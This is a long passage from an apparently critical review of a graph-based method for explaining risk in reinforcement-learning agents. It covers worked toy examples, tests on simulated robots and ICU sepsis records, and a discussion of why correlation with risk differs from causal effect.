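| −1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Safe | 1 |
| −1, −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Safe | −0.5 |

Six states are safe and seven are risky. Every safe state scores 1.5 or less and every risky one 2.5 or more, so the line $v - 0.5d = 2$ separates them perfectly. Other lines would too, but this one leaves the widest margin. Its weights give

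$$g = (-0.5,\ +1)$$

for gap and speed, which points towards higher speed and a smaller gap.

The sizes of the weights depend on the units, so speed's larger weight doesn't mean that it matters twice as much as the gap. In the table, the gap varies over 9 units and the speed over 4. Across these ranges, the gap changes the score by 4.5 and the speed changes it by 4, so the two matter about equally. Davoodi and Komeili scaled all the walker's features to run from 0 to 1 before building its graph, which makes the weights easier to compare.

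A linear classifier needs examples of both labels. From a supercritical state such as (2, 4), every action leads to another risky state, so the whole reachable set is risky and there is nothing to separate. The method can therefore explain the danger to a cart that might still stop, but has no direction to offer for one that is certain to crash. (Merging can blur this, because a node that counts as fatal may also contain harmless states with safe exits.)

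### Where the actionable features come in

The calculation does not check whether a feature is actionable, so a person has to do that before or after the fit.

After the fit, the person reads $g$ and picks out the features that someone could influence. For the cart, speed is the obvious one, since it is easy to imagine raising or lowering it. According to $g$, a larger gap would also be safer, but no action enlarges the gap. The driver can only make it shrink faster or more slowly. Two steps of braking leave a gap of 3, while two steps at constant speed leave none. So the gap is actionable when compared with what it would be if the driver did nothing, but not when compared with its present value.

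Using the reachable set filters out some features that aren't actionable, because a feature that stays constant for $n$ actions, such as floor friction, cannot help separate risky states from safe ones. But a feature that changes on its own, such as a dying gust of wind, can still receive a large weight, as can a feature that the machine changes in ways nobody could picture.

The other option is to build better features before making the graph. For the cart, a good choice would be the room to spare,

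$$m = d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2},$$

which is the gap that would remain after the hardest possible braking. A state is risky exactly when $m$ is negative. Braking leaves $m$ unchanged, holding the speed lowers it by $v$, and accelerating lowers it by $2v + 1$. A driver can predict all of this, though no action ever raises $m$. The drawback is that only someone who already understands how the cart stops could have written the formula. Nobody has an equivalent for a walker with 24 features, and an engineer who had one would have less need of an explanation.

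### Choosing the node radius

Suppose two carts start at speed 3, with measured gaps of 6.00 and 6.01. The first brakes and stops, while the second accelerates and crashes. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than 0.01, the runs share no nodes, and the only exit from each state is the one its own run took. Risk then spreads from the crash back to the start of the second run. The graph labels a gap of 6.01 as risky and a gap of 6.00 as safe, though the larger gap is safer. Davoodi and Komeili make the general point that with a very small $\epsilon$, every state of a failed run counts as supercritical and every state of a successful run as safe.

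A large $\epsilon$ can make the program mark safe states as risky and risky states as safe. If (0, 1), where the cart can still stop, shares a node with the crash at (−1, 1), that one fatal state makes the node risky. The error then spreads to (1, 2), whose only escape is to (0, 1), and to (3, 3), whose only escape is to (1, 2). If instead (1, 2) shares a node with (1, 3), the node has a safe exit that only the slower cart can take, so the program marks (1, 3) as safe even though a cart there is certain to crash.

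Robots that plan routes through a graph of remembered states have the same problem. In *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning* (2020), each state in the memory can introduce several transitions that the robot cannot make. The method merges states only when they pass a consistency test and then removes the impossible transitions that remain, whereas Davoodi and Komeili test only for distance.

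In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how many safe actions a safety system must refuse when it groups states coarsely. They simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block, grouped similar states and actions into cells, and calculated the share of safe transitions whose cell also contained an unsafe one. They prove that a safety system that gives one verdict per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to refuse every unsafe one in the data. With the best of three ways of encoding the camera images, the share was 37% when they divided the states into 200 groups, about 45% with 100 groups and about 53% with 50.

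Finer groups did not help much when the encoding left out something important. With an encoder trained only to predict what happens next, the share was still about 85% at 200 groups, because the encoder had discarded the block's position. By the same logic, no value of $\epsilon$ can fix a graph whose state features omit the source of the danger.

A given $\epsilon$ also allows less difference per feature as the number of features grows. Over the walker's 24 scaled features, the radius of 0.2 that Davoodi and Komeili used allows a typical difference of about 0.04 per feature. They report that good values of $\epsilon$ depend on the problem, but in continuous environments the results mostly changed gradually with $\epsilon$.

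### Choosing the search depth

If $n$ is too small, the explanation comes late. For example, when the cart has a gap of 20 and a speed of 3, every state it can reach in two actions is safe, so a search to depth 2 finds no direction of risk. But three accelerations would take the cart to a gap of 5 at speed 6, where it needs 15 units to stop. A search to depth 3 would find this unsafe state.

If $n$ is too large, the search includes states that have little to do with the current one, and $g$ becomes less reliable. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because each additional step triples the number of action sequences for the cart.

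Small changes in $n$ can change the relative weights of the features. From (6, 3), the line with the widest margin gives gap and speed weights of equal size at $n = 1$, gives speed twice the weight of gap at $n = 2$, and gives them weights of equal size again at $n = 3$, when the set has grown to 24 states. The signs stay the same throughout. Davoodi and Komeili also found their results fairly sensitive to $n$, although the range of useful values was small and easy to explore. It seems wise to compute $g$ at several depths and rely mainly on the signs that persist.

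### What a linear fit hides

The true boundary between the cart's safe and risky states is a curve, because at speed $v$, one more unit of speed requires $v$ more units of gap. The fitted line always requires two more units of gap for each additional unit of speed. This works for the states in the table but fails beyond them. The state (9, 5) has a score of 0.5, well on the safe side of the line, although the cart needs 10 units to stop and has only 9.

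Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how such errors grow as the neighbourhood widens. They approximated a neural network trained on wine data with a linear fit and a piecewise linear fit, using the same sampling method for both. In the smallest neighbourhood, both fits had a typical error of less than 0.01 in the predicted probability. In a neighbourhood ten times as wide, the error was 0.21 for the linear fit and 0.11 for the piecewise linear fit. A piecewise linear fit might suit the cart too, but it doesn't give a single weight per feature, so the user would have to read a different slope for each range of speeds.

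Two separate dangers can cancel out. For example, a robot on a narrow bridge can step one unit left or right and falls off at −3 or +3. If it stands in the middle and $n = 3$, it can reach both edges, and a linear regression of risk on sideways position has a slope of exactly zero, so the only feature that matters gets no weight. If the robot stands at +1 and $n = 2$, it can reach only the right edge, and $g$ correctly points to the right. Raising $n$ to 4 brings the left edge within reach, and the slope is zero again.

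*Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) contains a similar case for LIME, in which one class lies between two regions of another. The weights were stable deep inside a region, but near the boundaries they changed considerably with the size of the neighbourhood. States near a boundary are usually the ones that interest a user asking about risk. Davoodi and Komeili leave "multiple distinct risk areas" to future work. Until then, a user could group the risky nodes by the kind of failure they lead to and fit a line to each group.

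Correlated features cause a different problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example that is easy to adapt to a robot. One sensor reads the robot's tilt $s$ plus the vibration of its motors $d$ (not a gap here), so $x_1 = s + d$. Another reads only the vibration, so $x_2 = d$. The tilt is $x_1 - x_2$, so a linear model of the tilt has weights of +1 and −1. The model uses the second sensor only to subtract the vibration from the first sensor's reading. Vibration has nothing to do with falling in this example, but someone who read the weights as a direction of risk would think that less vibration makes a fall more likely.

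Gjølbye and colleagues correct for this by measuring how each feature varies with the fitted model's output. If tilt and vibration are independent, the vibration sensor's importance drops to zero. The correction needs data from near the state in question. The reachable set already supplies that data, so the correction should also be applicable to $g$.

Every point in the reachable set comes from a logged state, so the fit at least rests on combinations of feature values that have occurred. This is one advantage over the usual practice. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticizes LIME because its typical sampling ignores the dependencies between features, which can make explanations inconsistent. In the cart's 13 states, gap and speed have a correlation of −0.61, because a faster cart has used up more of its room. Altering the two independently would produce combinations that the cart cannot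 reach in two steps.

### Learned world models in place of the graph

Davoodi and Komeili suggest that a neural network could replace the graph, because it would not have to group states and might extrapolate to states missing from the logs. Robotics researchers now often train such networks, called world models, to predict what will happen after each possible action. Many of these models compress camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict future latent states.

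Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a world model to find the states from which a robot can no longer avoid failure. They train a classifier $\ell$ that is negative for failures, such as sweets spilled from a bag, and then approximate a safety value $V$ that satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\},$$

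where $f(s,a)$ is the predicted next state. This does the same job as the backward spread of risk. $V$ is negative if the state is already a failure or if even the best action leads to a state with a negative $V$. It also measures how close the danger is. If $\ell$ is the cart's gap, then $V$ is exactly the room to spare, $m$, which nobody had to design by hand.

In one simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In a recorded failure, $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had visibly fallen by step 28.

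A world model inherits the gaps in its data, just as a graph does. Nakamura and colleagues trained one for a simulated car using only runs in which the car went straight or turned left. The resulting $V$ wrongly marked states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. A world model can also be wrong about situations its data covers. Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie* that prediction errors can make a safety estimate too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident. These errors can accumulate over an imagined sequence of actions, according to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026). Replacing the graph therefore does not remove the limit on how far ahead an explanation can reach. Nakamura and colleagues stopped each of their car's imagined runs after 25 steps.

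The latent state of that car was a list of 544 unnamed numbers, so a direction of risk in those numbers would be useless to a driver as an explanation. A world model can replace the graph only if it predicts named features, such as joint angles, or if something translates its predictions into a form people can read.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, use pictures to explain a controller's choices. They add a model that runs backwards, from an outcome and an action to the state before it. When a user asks why the controller did not take some other action, the program generates an image of a situation in which the controller would have taken it. In a study with 70 people, those who saw these images identified what had gone wrong in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for those who did not. The images show how the surroundings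 would have to differ, and a person can sometimes make those changes, but the images do not measure risk.

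## Tests in a walking robot, a lander, a grid world and intensive care

Davoodi and Komeili tested their method on three simulated tasks (Bipedal Walker, a lunar lander and a grid world with lava) and on the records of intensive care patients. The table gives the rough size of each test. The number of logged states per node matters because a node with only one or two states can show little beyond what happened in a single run.

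| Test | Logged states | Nodes | States per node | Node radius $\epsilon$ | Search depth $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 600,000 | 150,000 | 4 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Lander | 400,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Grid world | 1,000,000 | 42 | 24,000 | 0.01 | 3 to 10 |
| Intensive care | 270,000 | 170,000 | 1.6 | 0.2 | – |

### The walking robot

About 900 of the walker's 150,000 nodes were risky. When Davoodi and Komeili explained a state close to a fall, they treated the angle and speed of the front hip as actionable. They called the hull's angle and vertical velocity "hardly actionable", although both had noticeable weights.

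The paper also sets aside the lidar readings, despite their large weights. These readings probably change as the robot falls, because its hull gets closer to the ground. The exact weights may also depend on the software version. According to Gymnasium, the current version of the walker returns the closest lidar trace, while earlier versions returned the furthest.

The next experiment compared three controllers, called bad, better and good, that had trained for about 130,000, 320,000 and 700,000 epochs. At every step of a run, a program searched up to six actions ahead for the nearest risky node. The charts of this distance differ noticeably between the three controllers, even though all the recorded runs were non-fatal and a count of falls would have been zero for each. It is useful for a safety measure to distinguish controllers when none of them has fallen.

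The evidence is weaker than it may look, though, because it consists of charts of individual runs, without averages. The controllers also seem to come from the same training that supplied the log, so the graph would have covered their usual postures well. A controller trained another way might move through postures that the log lacks. The distance depends only on the risk labels and the search, so this evidence supports the graph but does little to show whether the feature weights make good explanations.

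Davoodi and Komeili plotted the weights over a whole run by the bad controller, with one column for each of 1,000 steps and one row for each of the 24 features. Blue marks a positive weight and red a negative one. The colours stay similar for most of the run, which suggests that the robot spent that time in a posture likely to fail in one particular way. They concluded from the angles of the two hips that it was likely to fall backwards. An engineer could use this diagnosis to check, for example, whether the reward favours leaning back. A stronger test of the diagnosis would be to run the controller many times until the robot falls and count how often it lands on its back.

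The way they scaled the picture is a weakness. They divided each column by its largest weight, so the strongest feature always gets 1 or −1. If that feature is a lidar reading, every other colour in the column fades. A pale colour for the hip may mean that the hip hardly matters, or only that a lidar weight in the same column is five times as large.

### The lander

The lander is a small spacecraft that starts at the top of the screen and has to land on a pad. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* has eight state features: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of turning, and a contact flag for each leg. A main engine pushes the craft and two side engines turn it.

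Davoodi and Komeili used the lander task to separate risk from failure. A craft that landed beside the pad had failed its mission, but only a crash counted as fatal. About 300 of the 4,000 nodes were supercritical, and the smaller, sparser graph made it feasible to search ten actions ahead. The three controllers had trained for about 10,000, 23,000 and 350,000 epochs. The authors judged the distance to risk informative here too. It should not serve as a measure of skill, however, since a craft can stay far from any crash and still land in the wrong place.

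In the most interesting result, nearly all the weights in the direction of risk changed sign for part of one run by the bad controller. The authors explain that the craft had been in danger of tipping too far to one side and crashing, and was now in danger of tipping too far to the other. This is a good argument for explaining one state at a time, because an average over the run would have mixed the two dangers and might have given the tilt hardly any weight.

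Tilt also shows how much a feature's actionability depends on the machine. The walker's hull angle was hardly actionable, but the lander has side engines specifically to change its angle. The effect of a burst is still a little hard to predict, because a known bug makes the position of the side engines, and therefore their turning force, depend on the lander's orientation.

The authors called the vertical position non-actionable and irrelevant. "Irrelevant" is convincing, because crashes always happen at ground level, so low altitude accompanies every crash, whatever the pilot did wrong. "Non-actionable" is harder to accept, since the main engine works against gravity and a person can easily picture firing it to stay higher. A falling craft might not climb at all within ten actions, but it would still end up higher than with the engine off. The better reason to ignore altitude is that the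 craft has to come down to land, so advice to stay high would prevent landing as well as crashing.

Interpreting the lander weights also requires checking the units, which are inconsistent according to Gymnasium. A horizontal distance of 1 in the state is one and a half times as long as a vertical distance of 1, so equal weights on the two do not mean equal danger per unit of length unless the features are rescaled first.

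### The grid world and the comparison with LIME

In the grid world, an agent walks around a map of floor, walls and lava. It can go forward one tile, turn left or turn right. Its state is a view of 5 × 5 tiles in the direction it faces, and each feature is the type of one tile. Davoodi and Komeili chose this task partly because they judged that none of these features is actionable. An explanation in terms of "making this tile more lava and less wall" would be very hard to interpret.

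They therefore replaced the view with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, which give the agent's position relative to its starting point and direction. A million transitions by a randomly moving agent produced a graph of only 42 nodes. Searches from the starting position found no risky node at depth 3 or at any other depth they tried, up to 10, so the method returned no direction of risk. The coordinates seem to be the whole state. If so, the deepest search covered ten moves between tiles and any number of turns, because turning does not change the coordinates.

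Then they explained the same position with LIME. They shifted $x$ and $y$ independently by whole numbers from −3 to 3 and ignored positions inside walls. The remaining positions got the label 1 if they were lava and 0 if they were not. LIME returned

$$g = (53.74,\ 0),$$

which means that risk grows to the right. There was lava on that side, but a wall stood in the way, so the agent could not have followed this direction to the danger.

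Both methods used the same hand-built coordinates, so actionability cannot explain why their answers differed. LIME went wrong because it sampled positions that were close on the map and ignored how the agent moves. If the authors had also dropped every position more than ten moves away, LIME's sample would have contained no lava for it to point to. The test makes a good case for using transition data, but it doesn't show that actionable features make explanations better.

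It also never shows the method using the coordinates that were built for it. At the one position reported, the right answer was that there was no risk nearby, so only LIME gave the coordinates any weights. A test of actionability would keep the graph the same and vary the features. For a position beside lava, an experimenter could compute one explanation from tile types and another from coordinates, then see which helps people steer away.

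Davoodi and Komeili admit that the case is extreme but still conclude from it that perturbation methods are unsuitable for reinforcement learning. One position on one custom map is weak support for such a general claim. The fault is real, though, and it affects actionable features too. A person can normally picture raising $x$ by turning and walking, but at this position a wall blocked the way. Features listed in advance as actionable may therefore not be actionable in a given state.

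### What building features gains and loses

A person can easily predict how a step forward changes the coordinates, because only one of them changes, and by exactly 1. The same step changes many of the 25 tile features at once, in a pattern that depends on the map.

Still, the claim that the original view has no actionable features seems too strong. If the tile straight ahead is lava, a person can picture turning left and, because the view includes the tiles to the side, can say what will be in front afterwards. The type of the tile ahead is therefore actionable by the definition. It is also closer to what matters than $x$ is, because "there is lava in front of you" identifies the danger, whereas "risk grows with $x$" gives only a direction.

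The coordinates also leave out the agent's heading, so two agents on the same tile get the same explanation even if one faces lava and the other faces away. What the method learns about $x = 3$ on one map doesn't carry over to another, where that tile may be ordinary floor, whereas lava looks the same on every map.

The coordinates also become unreliable if moves can misfire, because the program works them out from the actions taken since the start. Frozen Lake is a similar grid with holes in place of lava. In the version that Rieder and colleagues use for their decision trees, every move has a 5% chance of slipping in a different direction. The chance of at least one slip in 20 moves is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and after a slip the coordinates are probably wrong.

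Rieder and colleagues also build features by hand, but they add more to the state than they remove. For Frozen Lake, they keep the coordinates and add the distance to the nearest hole, both overall and in each of the four compass directions. Under the resulting short tree for dangerous states, the agent goes east if the nearest hole in that direction is far enough away, and otherwise heads for the nearest safe state. These distances mean the same thing on any map, and a person can imagine changing them.

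In Rieder and colleagues' aircraft example, the aircraft has to stay close to the centreline of a taxiway and can stray to either side. In a linear fit of risk on signed position, the effects on the two sides cancel out, as they did for the robot in the middle of the narrow bridge. Rieder and colleagues therefore include the absolute value of the centreline error as a separate feature. On the bridge, doing the same would raise the slope from zero to about 0.35 per unit, since risk grows with distance from the middle. They also keep the signed error, because the pilot can't tell from the absolute value which way to steer.

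In these examples, a person had to understand the danger before building the feature. Rieder and colleagues hope to generate such features automatically in future work.

### Patients with sepsis

The last test concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other researchers had already proposed using reinforcement learning to find treatment strategies for it. Davoodi and Komeili took records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays, and described each patient by 47 health features in four-hour intervals. Clinicians made the decisions in these records, so the method now explained the risks run by human decision makers.

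The authors graded the risk here instead of labelling nodes safe or risky, and gave each node $s$ a starting value based on deaths. If $s_{fatal}$ of the $s_{total}$ states in the node are states in which the patient died, then

$$R_0(s) = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \dfrac{s_{fatal}}{2\,s_{total}} & \text{if } s_{fatal} > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They then updated all the nodes 50 times by the rule

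$$R_{i+1}(s) = (1-l)\,R_i(s) + l\,\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k R_i(k)^2\,V(s,k)}{\sum_k V(s,k)}}.$$

Here $k$ runs over the nodes that follow $s$ in the records, $V(s,k)$ is the number of transitions from $s$ to $k$, and $l$ is a learning rate of 0.01. Each update keeps 99% of a node's value and takes the other 1% from the nodes that follow it. The formula uses the square root of the average squared risk, which gives dangerous nodes more weight than a plain average would. If half the patients move to a node with risk 1 and half to a node with risk 0, the plain average is 0.5, but the formula uses 0.71.

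The result lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability of death. A node with one death among 100 states starts at 0.505, and a node in which all 100 states are deaths starts at 1. The authors started fatal nodes at 0.5 or above so that the signal would not get lost in the updates.

How early the warning appears depends heavily on the number of updates. Consider a patient who dies and whose states share no nodes with anyone else's. The formula does not define the update for a node without successors, so this example assumes that the final node keeps its starting value of 1. After 50 updates, the risk is 0.39 four hours before death, 0.09 eight hours before and 0.01 twelve hours before. After 500 updates, the risk twelve hours before death would be 0.88, even though the patient's condition is the same.

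This affects how to read the paper's two charts. One shows a patient who died and the other a patient who recovered, and in the first the risk is evident before the death. But with 270,000 states in 170,000 nodes, at least 70,000 nodes must hold a single state. If the graph included the two patients' records, as it appears to have done, the first patient's own death would raise the risk shown for the hours before it. The curve could rise even if the 47 features had nothing to do with survival.

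Davoodi and Komeili say they have no robust way to prove that the risk values are valid. They also used linear regression to compute directions of risk for patients, and they point out that a proper evaluation would need real-world experiments, which health and ethical concerns may rule out. That is fair for the directions, because finding out whether changing a feature helps a patient means changing it. The risk values would be easier to check, because someone could build the graph from some of the patients and test whether it predicts deaths among the others.

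The paper does not sort the 47 features into actionable and non-actionable ones, though the distinction would matter a great deal when treating patients. For example, a doctor can raise a patient's blood pressure with drugs but cannot change the patient's age.

### Who decided which features were actionable

In the simulated tasks, Davoodi and Komeili decided themselves which features were actionable, and nobody outside the team used the explanations. Some of their classifications, such as that of the hip, are easy to accept. But under their own definition, the lander's altitude and the tile in front of the grid-world agent could each be classified the opposite way. A second judge might well have disagreed with them, but there wasn't one, so the rate of disagreement is unknown.

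They also write that human users can usually pick out the more useful features because they understand the environment. This may be true of people who already know how a walker falls, but it is an assumption about everyone else. The method relies on that assumption because the raw output gives some of its largest weights to lidar readings. The authors left the lidar rows out of the close-up of the walker's run, partly to save space and partly because they considered them irrelevant. A user who saw all 24 rows might have started with the brightest, including some of the lidar rows.

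The lack of a user test is common in the field. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people, and 128 (0.7%) had run some form of human study. The share is nearly a quarter among the works on reinforcement learning that Saulières reviews. The two counts used different methods, and a keyword search probably misses some studies and includes many papers that propose no explanation. By either count, most authors in the field judge whether their explanations are clear without testing them on users.

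### Later studies of walking and driving

More recent studies have used larger simulations to look for features associated with failure. In *STATE-NAV*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied Digit, a two-legged robot, on randomly generated slopes, bumps and rough ground. They divided its walking into gait cycles, labelled each cycle by whether the robot fell within the next two steps, and fitted a separate logistic regression to each candidate feature. The best predictor was the angle between the body and the foot on the ground. Its AUC was 0.906, so it ranked a cycle before a fall above an ordinary one about 91% of the time. The sideways centre of pressure was second, at 0.879, while traction, a common choice for wheeled robots, reached only 0.770.

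They did not tell the robot to keep this angle small because, they explain, the robot places its foot further from its body to recover from a disturbance, so a large angle is partly a sign that it is already recovering. Instead, they used the angle, which was the best predictor of falls, as a warning for a planner that controls the robot's speed. They trained a neural network to predict the angle from the shape of the ground and the commanded speed. For each patch of ground, the planner lowers the speed from 0.5 metres per second in small steps until the predicted angle, with a margin for uncertainty, is within a limit.

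Yoon and colleagues chose speed as an input and rejected joint values, because these change too quickly for a planner to treat as decisions. For the earlier walker, Davoodi and Komeili treated a joint angle as the actionable part of their explanation. Both choices are reasonable, because an engineer looking for a fault in the training can think about how a hip swings, while a planner choosing a route can only set the pace and the heading.

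Digit reached the goal in all ten runs in three of the four environments and in eight of ten in the hardest. The closest comparison, a planner that weighed the network's predicted instability against the length of the path, succeeded in eight of ten runs on a ramp and six of ten in the hardest environment. Differences of two runs in ten are small, but the comparison planner did worse in both environments. Yoon and colleagues did not test whether a person would understand the map of safe speeds.

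In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,122 simulated tests of a lane-keeping system. In half of them the car left its lane. From 200 features of the road and the car, they kept those with a correlation of at least 0.3 with the outcome. The strongest correlate was the length of the road, which no driver controls. Its correlation was −0.71, so shorter roads went with more failures, although the researchers write that road length "does not directly influence AV operation". The car's maximum altitude had a correlation of 0.47. They interpret this as a by-product of fast, sharp turns, in which the car rolls slightly and the sensor registers a change in height.

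The steering features, which a controller can influence most directly, had correlations of about 0.4. From the whole set of features, the authors infer that failures tend to happen where a long straight section ends in a sharp bend, because the car picks up speed and then has to steer abruptly. This is the most useful finding in the study for a driver, who can slow down before a bend. But none of the 16 selected features measures speed. The authors used their knowledge of driving to interpret the list, much as Davoodi and Komeili interpreted the features of the walker's hips.

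The study also indicates how much information an explanation would lose if it kept only the features that the car can change. The best classifier, a random forest, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.936 with both sets of features, 0.889 with the road features alone and 0.783 with the car's own behaviour alone. The road features, which the car cannot change, therefore carried much of the information about whether it would fail. They can still be useful to the engineers who design tests, for whom Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues write, because those engineers can make a road shorter or a bend sharper.

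Obstacles on a track are similar, because the person testing the car can remove them even though the car cannot. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) repeatedly run a simulated car with some of the obstacles removed. They distinguish the smallest sets of obstacles that reproduce a crash on their own from the smallest sets whose removal prevents it. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone would not have caused it. Someone who wants to change the scene to prevent the crash needs the second kind of set, which a list of what caused the crash does not provide. The car may still crash after that change, because Yaacov and colleagues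 count a crash as prevented even if the car hits a different obstacle instead.

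## Why correlation with risk is not enough

An engineer who wants to make a robot safer by changing one of its state features needs to know whether the feature correlates with risk, whether anyone can change it, and whether changing it lowers the risk. The weights in $g$ show whether the feature correlates with risk, and Davoodi and Komeili's criterion covers only whether someone can change it. The method does not test whether changing it would lower the risk.

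Davoodi and Komeili do not consistently distinguish a feature's correlation with risk from the effect of changing it. They define the direction of risk as one in which changing the state raises the risk, which is a claim about effect. But their example of an actionable feature is one whose increase "is correlated to increased risk". When they interpret the walker's weights, they again claim an effect, concluding that raising the angle and speed of the front leg "will result in a risky situation", although the linear fit measures only correlation.

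### Correlated features that make poor levers

A feature can correlate with danger because the danger causes it. The walking robot slows down as it falls, so a drop in horizontal velocity correlates with falling, which Davoodi and Komeili call an obvious phenomenon. Restoring the robot's forward speed mid-fall would not bring its feet back under its body.

A feature can also correlate with risk because both have the same cause. In a driving example from *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a hazard on the road makes a crash more likely and also makes the driver brake, which turns on the dashboard's brake indicator. The indicator therefore correlates with danger, but disabling it would not remove the hazard, and releasing the brake to turn it off would make a crash more likely. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee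 with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The gripper's distance from the bowl would then correlate with the risk of knocking over the cup, but moving the bowl would not protect the cup.

Some features contribute to the danger but cannot be changed in the moment. A drone with a heavy parcel may be more likely to crash in a gust, but the pilot cannot make the parcel lighter in flight.

A system can change other features, but not far enough or not in time. In the gas turbine's supercritical state, for example, the controller cannot cut the fuel fast enough to prevent a failure. In the grid world, a wall prevented the agent from following LIME's advice.

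The criterion rules out the parcel's weight and, if applied separately to each state, the turbine's fuel and the blocked move in the grid world. It still allows features that are consequences of the danger or share a cause with it, if a person can imagine changing them.

### A warning light on the cart

Suppose the cart from the earlier example has a warning light that is on whenever the gap $d$ is at most 1. The 13 states the cart can reach from a gap of 6 and a speed of 3 divide as follows.

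| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 6 | 1 |
| Light off | 1 | 5 |

The light's correlation with risk is 0.69, almost as high as the speed's 0.74. But covering the light doesn't change where the cart is, how fast it is going or how hard it can brake.

Causal inference has a notation for this difference. If the cart is equally likely to be in any of the 13 states, a person who sees the light can conclude that

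$$P(\text{risk} \mid \text{light on}) = \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.86, \qquad P(\text{risk} \mid \text{light off}) = \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.17.$$

These probabilities come from observing. For a person who sets the light by hand, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{risk} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{risk} \mid do(\text{light off})) = \tfrac{7}{13} \approx 0.54.$$

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) explains how to work out the second kind. The method starts with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effects, and deletes only the arrows that lead into the variable someone is setting. For the cart, this deletes the arrow from the gap to the light. The gap and the speed still determine the risk, so 7 of the 13 states are risky whatever the light is set to. In the paper's everyday example, visits to the doctor are correlated with illness, but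 staying away from the doctor does not make anyone healthier.

If we count the driver's hands as well as the cart's motor, the light meets every part of the definition of an actionable feature, since anyone can imagine covering it and predict the result. The driver can also keep the light off by braking, which, unlike covering it, lowers the risk because it lowers the speed. The effect of "turning the light off" therefore depends on how the driver does it, and an explanation that lists only the feature omits that information.

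Programs that learn to drive by copying people can make the same mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) studied a program whose camera image included the dashboard, with its brake indicator. As the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, such a program can achieve a low training error by braking only when the indicator is on, although the indicator is an effect of braking. A program that does this will not brake for the car in front. In Schulte and Poupart's notation, $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{indicator on})$ is close to 1, but $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{indicator on}))$ is the ordinary frequency of braking, which is far lower.

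### What the linear fit does with the light

The direction of risk has the same weakness, because the fit uses whatever separates risky states from safe ones. To see this, add the light to the cart's features as a 1 or a 0, and scale all three features to run from 0 to 1, as Davoodi and Komeili did for the walker. The linear classifier with the widest margin then has these weights, in units where the states nearest the boundary score +1 and −1:

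| Feature | Weight without the light | Weight with the light |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Gap | −9.0 | −0.4 |
| Light | – | 1.9 |

The light almost entirely replaces the gap as a predictor of risk. Speed and the light are enough to separate the risky states from the safe ones. If you add 1 to the speed whenever the light is on, every risky state scores at least 4 and every safe one at most 3. Someone who read these weights would rank the light well above the gap, although the gap affects whether the cart can stop and the light does not.

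Including the true cause among the features did not prevent this. Once the gap and the speed are known, the light adds no information about risk. But the fitting method favors small weights that separate the 13 states, and the light allows smaller weights than the gap does.

The reachable set removes some misleading correlations that a raw log would contain, because all its states follow from the same starting state. If the machine is deterministic and the nodes do not merge different states, the states differ only because of the actions taken since then, so no earlier event can make a feature correlate with the risk. The actions themselves still can, as when accelerating both turns on the light and leads to the crash.

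An actionable feature with a large weight may be the wrong one to change. Swinging the walker's front hip further and faster may well lead to a fall, as Davoodi and Komeili say. But a robot that is already pitching forward may swing its front leg quickly to catch itself, and slowing the leg would then make a fall more likely. Yoon and colleagues gave a similar reason for not telling Digit to keep its foot close to its body. Someone would have to change the hip's motion and count the falls to find out which explanation fits the walker.

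### Simulated interventions and causal models

That experiment is easy to run in a simulator, and for the cart, the earlier table already contains the results. If the driver brakes first, one of the three possible second actions leads to a risky outcome. If the driver holds the speed first, two do, and if the driver accelerates first, all three do. Repeating the nine runs with the light covered gives the same nine outcomes.

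With the walker, an engineer could save the simulator's state shortly before a fall, run it forward many times with the original command to the front hip and many times with a slightly weaker one, and compare how often the robot falls. The engineer could also set the hip angle directly in the saved state. That isolates the hip, but it may produce a posture the robot could never reach. Changing the motor command also moves the rest of the robot, so any benefit may not come from the hip angle itself. The motor test is probably more useful for fixing the controller, because it tests a change the robot can make.

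Logs can sometimes replace new experiments. Schulte and Poupart argue that when a controller learns from its own experience, the recorded frequency of each outcome after an action also measures the action's effect, because the learner has access to everything that influenced its choices. The walker's training log should therefore contain good evidence about the effects of motor commands. But Davoodi and Komeili's method does not use that evidence, because the graph leaves out the actions and the linear fit compares features instead.

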